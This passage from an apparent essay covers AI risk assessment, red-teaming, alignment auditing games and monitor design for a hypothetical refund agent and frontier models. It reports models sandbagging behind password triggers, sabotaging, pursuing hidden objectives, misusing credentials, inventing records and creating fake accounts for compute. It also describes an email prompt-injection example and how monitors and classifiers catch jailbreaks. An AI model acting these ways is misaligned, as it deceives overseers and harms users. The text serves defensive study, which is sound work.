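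Sampling from real conversations would not solve this. If one real conversation in 10,000 involves a forged record, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of containing none. The team has to add forged records deliberately, which it can do only if someone has already identified the risk.

The trials must also be independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. A tester can easily write 30 conversations and have a language model reword each of them a hundred times. If the agent's mistakes depend on the situation and hardly at all on the wording, those 3,000 trials give little more information than 30 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate should be closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent.

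### Linking tests to safeguards

So far the threshold applies only to the agent, but the loss also depends on any later check. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the agent and the check together. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark. A "key control indicator" is a measurable sign that a safeguard works, such as how many conversations a month get past a model's restrictions. Both depend on a "risk tolerance", the amount of risk that the developer, or preferably a regulator, has decided to accept. Once a developer has set any two of the three, they determine the third.

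If tests show that the refund agent pays 20 percent of forgeries, the expected loss is $18,000 a year. To reduce this to $4,500, a second check must catch 75 percent of the forgeries the agent misses. If a later version of the agent pays 40 percent, the check must catch 87.5 percent. A team that knew only the agent's score couldn't tell whether a particular check was good enough.

Campos and colleagues give an invented example for a frontier model. If the model solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, its developer must reach a stated level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. If it can't, it must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues want developers to settle these numbers before the final training run, when there is still time to build the safeguards and less commercial pressure to release.

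The proposal requires someone to work out what a benchmark score means in dollars or lives, which Campos and colleagues accept is still difficult. They suggest asking experts which hacking task an AI model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. That task could then go into a benchmark, whose results would have a known meaning from the start. Most existing benchmarks measure general skill, and people have to guess how it relates to harm.

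### A quantitative model of cyber misuse

SaferAI, the research organisation where Campos and Papadatos work, tried to make this link for real benchmarks in late 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, first with no useful AI and then with AI of increasing ability. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts invoices to the most capable states. The team chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, then removing combinations that were unrealistic, too similar to others or unlikely to benefit from AI.

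For each scenario, they calculate:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

The model calculates an attack's probability of success from its steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker must succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step worked. If an attack had four steps with a 50 percent chance each, about 6 percent of attempts would succeed. AI that raised one step to 90 percent would bring the total to about 11 percent. The same formula can also account for AI increasing harm in other ways, by attracting more attackers or letting each of them attack more often.

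The starting figures, for a world without useful AI, come from past incidents, published statistics and expert review. For the next stage, the team examined more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human group took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Many of the rejected benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with an attack, or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

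No data link a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, so the team asked experts. Nine of the 43 they approached agreed to take part. A typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step against a given target with help from an AI model that could solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert and, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

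The last step combines the experts' answers. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible damages, which shows how uncertain the experts were.

The team had the resources to consult human experts on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity specialists. When they tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, these gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times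 as large as the simulated experts'.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. Murray and colleagues had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, which makes this result less striking. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow skilled attackers down. They also gave narrower ranges than the starting figures had, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference, so part of the fall seems to be an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and that seems right.

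The results about the structure of an attack are more useful, although they depend on the same nine experts. The experts thought that without AI, a ransomware group would find it harder to gain higher access rights on a machine than to move between machines, but that with the AI of late 2025, moving between machines would be harder. A company that had built its bottleneck test around access rights would by then have been testing the easier step. The estimated risk also rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, which suggests that a developer with time for only one should run BountyBench.

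The model assumes that defenders don't improve, that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that, apart from the order of the steps, the factors don't affect one another. SaferAI had not yet compared its estimates with real incidents. In the comments under the summary, one critic doubted that the multiplication was worth doing. The critic argued that if attacks become profitable, many more people will attempt them, and victims who lose too much money will spend more on defence. Experts could account for both effects, in the critic's view, by estimating the total damage directly.

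SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. The critic was unconvinced, arguing that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

The critic seems right that the total is unreliable, but SaferAI seems right that the estimate is still useful, because a developer needs its separate parts to decide which step to test. Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk from worms both by combining parts in a formula and by asking respondents directly. The formula implied that widespread access to elite exploits would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The respondents' direct answers implied a risk three to five times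 higher than before. The two results are broadly compatible, but each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, all of whom had read the same draft report.

SaferAI compares its work to WASH-1400, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked the study's probabilities, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 developed from such faults. The comparison is a fair defence of publishing rough numbers, but it doesn't show that SaferAI's numbers are any good, because nuclear engineers could at least study how often valves and pumps fail.

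### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Most AI companies avoid these calculations and instead set thresholds on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum compares these capability thresholds with three alternatives. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk. A limit on the risk itself would be the most direct, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. A threshold can also be based on a specific outcome, such as breaking into a well-protected company network, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and test. Capability is a compromise because it is more closely related to risk than computing power is, and easier to measure than the risk itself.

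Capability thresholds also let a developer test a model before release, when it can still add safeguards, instead of waiting for data on attacks. Waiting could take too long because abilities sometimes arrive sooner than people expect. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert expected AI to put elite exploits within reach of a quarter of moderately skilled hackers in 2031, and the median forecaster expected this in 2029. After the survey, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call those forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model with the same ability and no safeguards would already put elite exploits within reach of that many hackers.

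A low score can be more informative than a high one when the test covers a bottleneck, a step that every attacker finds difficult. If a model can't help with that step, it matters much less how many attackers there are or how well their victims defend themselves. The Frontier Model Forum describes bottleneck tests as a way to show that the risk would stay low even if everyone had the model. This works only if the testers chose the right step and measured the model's best performance.

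A high capability score does not by itself show how much risk a model poses. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, but that developers treat them as its output. A model with the same score poses more risk if anyone can download it than if its developer runs it and watches for misuse. Risk also depends on defences, since a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them before anyone attacks.

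An evaluation may measure only part of a risk scenario, as an estimate for biological weapons shows. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a study of the other practical steps also gives worrying results. The yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about two million deaths per epidemic. A laboratory test of undergraduates could measure the ten-point increase, but the number of would-be terrorists and the deaths per epidemic have to be estimated from other sources.

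Testing one ability at a time can also miss risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ability that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with another ability or a new tool. A model might fall just below a company's thresholds for finding software flaws and for planning attacks, yet do both well enough to cause harm. The thresholds also focus on help for beginners. The Forum's cyber report finds that companies' frameworks generally don't cover help for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most damage.

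Capability thresholds are still useful despite these objections, because anyone can measure so little about attackers. A developer whose model crosses a threshold has good reason to add safeguards and investigate further, even without knowing the exact risk. But the score can't show when the safeguards are sufficient. To judge that, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of who would use the model, how they would get access to it and what obstacles they would face.

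### When the benchmark comes first

In principle, the risk determines the test, but the available tests can easily determine which risks are assessed. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on what people can already measure than on which risks matter most. A developer runs the benchmarks it already has because they are cheap, then reports the risks they seem to relate to. Risks without a benchmark get less attention, and after a few years of reports that leave them out, they start to look as if someone had judged them minor.

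Even SaferAI's risk model, which started from scenarios, has some of this problem. Of its nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk most in the one where an amateur sends deceptive emails. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's existing ability to write convincing personal messages and gather information about the victims. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests an AI's ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for this, so their largest estimated increase in risk depends on guessing how well an AI writes emails from how well it breaks into software, which they list as a limitation.

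The choice of which harm to measure can also depend on which measurements are available. SaferAI and Halstead and Righetti both measure damage in dollars, which makes different attacks comparable. But two of SaferAI's scenarios are attacks on critical infrastructure, which could kill people, and a reader who saw only the dollar totals might conclude that the harm was mainly financial.

The refund shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its team might find a public benchmark for customer-service agents that measures politeness, accuracy and how well an agent follows a written policy. Suppose the shop's agent scores 96 percent. The benchmark contains no forged records, so an agent that would pay a refund on every forged record could still get a perfect score. At the next review, the manager might see a high score for "refund handling" and not examine the risk of forgery any further.

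A simple way to catch untested risks is to add a column to the risk register for the test that covers each risk, and to leave it blank where there is none. The shop would then see that it had tested for false claims but not for forged records or disclosed addresses. A risk model can help a developer with hundreds of entries decide which blanks to fill first. Murray and colleagues recommend building new tests where the uncertainty about harm is greatest. For SaferAI, that would probably mean fewer hacking exercises and a trial of whether AI-written emails deceive people more often than emails fraudsters write themselves.

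## Red-teaming with and without a list of risks

A fixed test contains only the tricks its writers thought of. A red team can try another trick when one fails, as a fraudster would, whether it is looking for risks in the register or searching without a target.

### Briefing a directed red team

If the shop told two attackers only to "break" the refund agent, they might spend a week getting it to swear at customers, which would embarrass the shop but cost it little. The shop can write a much better brief from the register's entry on forged order records. In it, the attacker is a warehouse employee who wants to keep a $45 bag and get the money back. His login lets him change return records, and he can write to the agent as a customer, but he can't read its instructions. He knows how returns work but can't program. The team counts a success each time the agent sends a payment instruction for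 a bag that never came back, and records how many attempts each success took.

Changing any of these details would change the result. Attackers who could read the agent's instructions would find weaknesses that the employee would probably miss, and attackers without the login would test false claims instead of forged records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* similarly advises those testing a frontier model's maximum capabilities to assume a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than one with unlimited resources.

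Success can be hard to define when the harm is too serious to stage. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Success would be measured against the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays anyone who reports such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October with an automated system, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters. The measure is clear and fairly demanding, but it only compares the system with bounty hunters. Anthropic wanted the system partly because state-backed teams might one day attack the filters, and beating several hundred bounty hunters doesn't show that such a team would fail.

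### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that Microsoft's AI red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They describe every attack with the same five components. The table applies these components to their example of an AI assistant that summarises emails, and to the refund agent.

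| Component | Email assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant and the user's inbox | The agent, the order records and the payment link |
| Actor | A scammer | A warehouse employee |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Send an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to show a malicious link | Mark an unreturned bag as returned, then ask for a refund |
| Weakness | The model often can't tell its instructions from the text it is reading | Nobody compares the record with the shelf |
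| Impact | The user follows the link and loses data or installs malware | The shop loses $45 a bag |

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the impact, although it comes last in the table, and working back to the ways someone might cause it. In their experience, this is more likely to produce findings about real harm than starting from an attack technique. They anticipate impacts by asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

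A small model that can't read base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits, can't follow malicious instructions written in it. If a model can read images, attackers can also put instructions in images. Microsoft's team found one that usually refused typed requests for illegal material but often complied when the instructions appeared as text on an image. How much a failure matters also depends on the setting, since the same model might help with fiction in one product and summarise patient records in another. The refund agent can pay money and read addresses, and it works for a shop where many employees can edit the records. Those facts are enough to identify forged returns and leaked addresses as risks.

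The actor can also be a user who means no harm. In one operation, Microsoft's team played chatbot users who were depressed or spoke of harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately, although most safety research assumes an attacker. The refund team should therefore also play an honest customer who mistypes an order number and receives a stranger's refund.

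Attackers can exploit any part of a product, including the software around the AI model. Microsoft's team found a video application with an outdated component that could let a specially made file reach internal systems, without anyone having to fool the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most current work looks for flaws in models and overlooks the software and people around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support by comparing 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on the older practice in cybersecurity. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage, in which a security team would normally agree on its targets and rules, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Some teams may have planned without reporting it, so the gap in practice is probably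 smaller.

### Searching without a target

A team that spends its week forging returns has no reason to check whether the agent reads out addresses. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges this limit in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Its testers had looked for one specific kind of misbehaviour and thought it very unlikely that they had found every relevant kind. When they wrote scenarios for a broader set of misbehaviours, the model also created fake accounts in simulation to get free computing power and contacted simulated people for help.

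Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so it is hard to tell whether an open-ended search has worked. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers would not want, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

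Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. In one successful run, the agent examined the model's internals, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this with further checks. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data by meaning were essential to the agent's success, and an outside tester who can only chat with a model has neither.

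The success of three teams out of four is encouraging, but players of such a game can guess that something is hidden, and they can't play again once they know the answer. Researchers can run an AI agent from scratch as often as they like, which lets them measure how often it succeeds. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Their agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success.

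In other games, auditors had to pick out the bad models from a group. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without concealing it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) looked for models that hide an ability during a test. Two of their five models performed badly on some tasks unless the input contained a password.

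| What was there to find | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective in one model (Bricken and colleagues) | One AI agent | Success in 13% of runs |
| The same objective | Many agents with pooled findings | Success in 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours (Bricken and colleagues) | A second kind of agent, with a human to review its transcripts | 7 behaviours found |
| 14 behaviours across 56 models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | An agent that could only chat | Success in 35.5% of runs |
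| The same behaviours | The agent with its best extra tool | Success in 58.0% of runs |
| Three saboteurs among five models (Treutlein and colleagues) | An agent alone | 1 saboteur found |
| The same saboteurs | The agent and a researcher | All 3 found, no false alarms |
| Two sandbaggers among five models (Taylor and colleagues) | A human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| The same sandbaggers | The team, now allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

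These rates aren't comparable with one another, and flaws that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. But the rates are low enough that an audit that finds nothing can't prove a model has no hidden problems.

The sandbagging result is the most sobering because the team knew exactly which risk to look for and had 240 person-hours. In the first phase, the team accused all three harmless models, partly because its opponents had given them suspicious habits such as switching languages. Suspecting the right risk is of limited use without a test that can confirm it. The most effective test was to train each model on a single correct answer. This restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

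In the sabotage game, the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. For two of the three saboteurs, however, it lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall report. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the researcher knew to look for sabotage. A reader with no particular harm in mind would have had a harder job.

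### Dividing the effort: the four areas of SOTIF

Car engineers also have to divide their time between dangers they have listed and dangers they haven't. ISO 21448, or SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken but its design isn't good enough, as when the software mistakes a pedestrian for something else. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the standard's four areas, which classify situations by whether they are known and whether they are safe. The refund agent's situations include examples of each.

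| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A customer returns a bag and gets the money back | An employee marks an unreturned bag as returned |
| Unknown | A customer writes in rhyme, which nobody has tried, and the agent copes | The agent reads out a stranger's address, and nobody has noticed yet |

Engineers try to shrink both the known and the unknown unsafe areas. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety argument for an automatic brake that detects pedestrians, describes how. In verification, engineers check that the car meets its requirements in each known hazardous situation. In validation, they look for unknown hazardous situations, which become known once found. Directed red-teaming roughly corresponds to verification, and open-ended red-teaming to validation.

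According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers assess the known dangers explicitly but have to show statistically that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard also requires them to keep monitoring cars on the road after release, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

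The refund team could estimate its unknown area with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a team examines *n* randomly chosen conversations and sees *f* kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about *f*/*n*. For example, if the team reads 200 conversations and finds nine kinds of failure, six of them only once, the chance is about 6/200, or 3 percent. At a million conversations a year, about 30,000 would contain kinds of failure missing from the register, so the team would have good reason to continue the open-ended search.

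The estimate works only if future customers behave like those in the sample, and fraudsters won't. It also doesn't show how bad the missing failures are. The SOTIF areas have the same limitation, because their size represents the number of situations, not the risk. An open-ended search might find ten new ways to make the agent rude while a directed team finds one way to empty the shop's account.

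The shop should therefore start with directed attacks on the few listed risks that could ruin it. It should then spend most of the remaining time on open-ended search, as long as the search keeps finding new kinds of failure. As these become rare, it can move people back to directed attacks until a new model or tool arrives.

### Which should come first

One view is that people can discover the risks of a general-purpose model only by probing it. Sinha and colleagues observe that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways that humans don't predict. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, and so can't be relied on when a model gains a new ability. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them alter tasks to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these agents caught models using other people's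 credentials, and making up replacement records without telling the user. A risk workshop might well have listed the misuse of credentials, but I doubt many would have listed the invented records.

Microsoft's own example is less clear-cut. Its team connected a language model to speech software and showed that the system could run a telephone scam from start to finish. No benchmark covered this, but the team had already suspected that more persuasive models could help scammers and built the system to find out.

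On the opposite view, probing without a risk model produces anecdotes that nobody can rank. Bricken and colleagues' red-teaming agent found that Claude 4 could drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations turn to gratitude and mysticism. Nobody would have put that on a list of risks, which favours probing. But it is hard to say whether the discovery should delay a release, because no scenario connects it to a harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that even when a prompt produces a plainly harmful answer, testers may not know how often it will do so, why it does, or which other prompts would work.

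Critics have also called red-teaming "security theater", a show of activity that reassures the public. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) reports this criticism from earlier research and links it to teams' freedom to choose their threat models. If that is right, having a risk model does not solve the problem by itself, since a company can tell its red team to imitate an attacker the company expects to beat.

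Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, offers some support to both sides. The company argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. According to Business Standard, it recommends starting from a clearly defined question about the behaviour under test, which supports those who want a risk model first. But it also warns that single prompts miss harms that develop over a conversation. In its example, a user asks for help finding a partner for a recently widowed relative, and only the whole conversation reveals a romance scam. Testers therefore choose the harm in advance but have a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so the conversation isn't scripted. The tested model fails if it goes wrong at any point.

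The company also criticises refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals but fail a person who needed support. A red team that measured success the same way would report no problems.

Teams can resolve much of the disagreement by working in repeated rounds. OpenAI checks the gaps that its auditor agents expose, turns them into fixed tests, and uses those tests to compare models and try out remedies. Microsoft similarly repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models. Once the refund team has caught its agent reading out a stranger's address, it can ask who would want one. A violent former partner might, which makes the risk far more serious than a $45 loss. A directed team can then play that person, and a fixed test can measure how often the agent reveals the address.

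So a team can rank an anecdote after finding it. But a developer can't wait for an open-ended search to find the risk of biological weapons before thinking about it. A search with live tools can also cause accidents.

### The idea of harm behind an open-ended search

Even without a list of targets, a red team needs somewhere to start and a way to recognise a problem. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes AI red teams as trying to cover a system's whole "harm surface" and using taxonomies of risk to organise their attacks. Teams that work this way can't cover risks that their taxonomy leaves out.

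Automated tools depend on similar choices. Petri, an auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues included in their comparison, develops conversations from short "seed" instructions. Its 106 default seeds mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. When the investigating agent received Petri's results, it spotted models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But its successes at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model questions about a third as often, and half of them pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised.

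The choice of seeds can also change which model looks worst. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) presents a method that starts from real coding sessions and needs no earlier cases of misbehaviour, although each seed names one behaviour to steer towards. Of three models tested with these seeds, DeepSeek V4 Pro misused colleagues' credentials most, GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed file permissions most often, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a diagnostic question as an instruction.

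Another method relies even less on the searcher's assumptions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) shows that retraining a limited part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows what triggers it. Someone still has to examine the behaviour that emerges and decide whether it matters.

Searchers can also look for anything strange, which requires only a sense of what is normal. This helped in the sabotage game, where the researcher found many incriminating transcripts among those with high scores for bizarre behaviour. But some harms look ordinary in each individual case. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it asked for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women.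 One picture of a female secretary shows nothing unusual, so the team had to suspect bias before it had a reason to count. Similarly, if the refund agent approved claims more readily when customers wrote fluent English, a tester could read hundreds of its well-argued decisions without finding one that looked wrong.

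## Choosing what to monitor

Bias in refund decisions shows up only across many cases, and real customers generate far more cases than a tester could. Monitoring can therefore reveal harms that a red team misses. But nobody can read a million conversations a year, so the shop has to decide what to watch for, and the risk register is the obvious place to start.

### From a risk to a monitor

To monitor a risk, a team chooses an observable sign of the harm, where to look for it, what level triggers an alarm, who responds and by when. Each choice depends on the risk scenario.

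If an employee forges a return record, a monitor that reads only the conversation won't detect it, because the return will look valid. The shop can detect the forgery only by comparing return records with the warehouse's count of goods received. A single mismatch may be a miscounted box, but two from one login in a month are suspicious. The alarm shouldn't go to anyone who can edit the records, because that person may be the forger. If the shop sends refunds overnight, someone must respond to the alarm by the evening.

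| Risk | Sign | Where to look | Alarm level | Response and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged record | The record shows a return but the warehouse count doesn't | Warehouse count | Two mismatches from one login in a month | A finance officer holds the refund before the nightly payments |
| False claim | Many customers report empty parcels in similar words | Conversations across all accounts | Five times the usual weekly number | A manager changes the rule that day, before the trick spreads |
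| Double payment | Two payments for one order | Payment log | One case | Software stops the second payment at once |
| Address disclosed | A reply contains someone else's address | The agent's reply, before the customer gets it | One case | Software blocks the reply, and a clerk reads it within an hour |
| Owed refund withheld | A customer complains | Complaints inbox | One case | A clerk checks the shelf within two days |

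A different monitor would be needed if the forger were an outsider who had broken into the courier's system. Every false entry would then come from the courier's own login, which already produces many honest mismatches. Campos and colleagues recommend giving each risk a "risk owner", one named person responsible for managing it. Each alarm could then go to that person instead of a shared inbox.

AI companies have also used the risks they identify to choose what to monitor. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets its Claude models operate a computer, it found in testing that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the new detection methods the company developed before launch and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

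OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors models in training, which it fears might break into other systems. Detectors therefore check a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, that it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

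Up to an hour could therefore pass, and whether that is too long depends on the scenario. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. An hour's delay would leave time to stop an attack at that speed, but a model working four times as fast could finish within the hour.

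The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers, so there is good reason to be selective. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and left some tool-using runs unmonitored. After its July 2026 incident, it began monitoring more of them.

Signs can also become unreliable. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated cyberattack as evidence of a well-funded group, but Anthropic reports that AI now gives individuals similar abilities. One espionage group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. So when a team updates its risk scenarios, it also has to review its monitors.

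### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the refund agent's million yearly conversations is fraudulent. The shop installs a monitor that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises about 10,090 alarms, of which only 90, or 0.9 percent, are real. In general, if *r* is the share of conversations that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

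share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When fraud is this rare, a better detection rate hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught every fraud, only 1 percent of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.009 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of how common fraud is. If the shop faced 2,000 forged requests a year, as the managers had earlier guessed, about 15 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A team can't tell from a monitor's accuracy alone how many clerks it needs.

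A second monitor can reduce false alarms. If it had the same accuracy as the first, checked only the 10,090 flagged conversations, and made mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 81 frauds and about 100 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, but the shop would miss 19 frauds instead of 10. The second monitor helps much less if both make the same mistakes.

### Severity and human attention

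A clerk who spent five minutes on each of the 10,090 alarms would need about 840 hours a year and would save the shop at most $4,050 (90 × $45). That is less than $5 an hour, so the shop would lose money by paying someone to read the alarms.

The result changes for a more severe risk. Suppose alarms about disclosed addresses are just as unreliable, but the managers put the average harm at $5,000 because some addresses will reach violent former partners. Each alarm then represents about $45 of expected harm, compared with 40 cents for an alarm about a forged return. The clerk should read the address alarms first. For suspected forgeries, software could hold the refund for a day while the warehouse checks its count. The automatic response has to be mild because more than 99 percent of the customers it affects are honest.

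Anthropic uses a similar ranking to monitor its computer-operating tool. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how a language model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually from one user. The model's instructions define tiers of harm with examples, and the tier it assigns helps determine which cases a person reviews. Summarising a user's whole activity can also expose harms that no single interaction reveals. A request to click a button, for example, might be ordinary software testing or part of a "click farm", which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

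Severity can also decide which outside reports get attention. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find the jailbreak. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

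For the largest AI services, even a ranked list may be too long for people to read. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of severe user vulnerability in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such cases. Spending five minutes reading each one would take more than 3,000 full-time staff, so a company would have to automate most of its response and study a sample.

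### Classifiers trained on written descriptions

Monitoring depends most directly on risk identification when a company trains a classifier from a written list of prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical weapons. The company wrote a "constitution" that listed harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A language model generated questions and answers for each category. The team then translated and reworded these, added known jailbreaks, and trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's replies. The second classifier scores each reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway through.

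With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of training, compared with 14 percent without them. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

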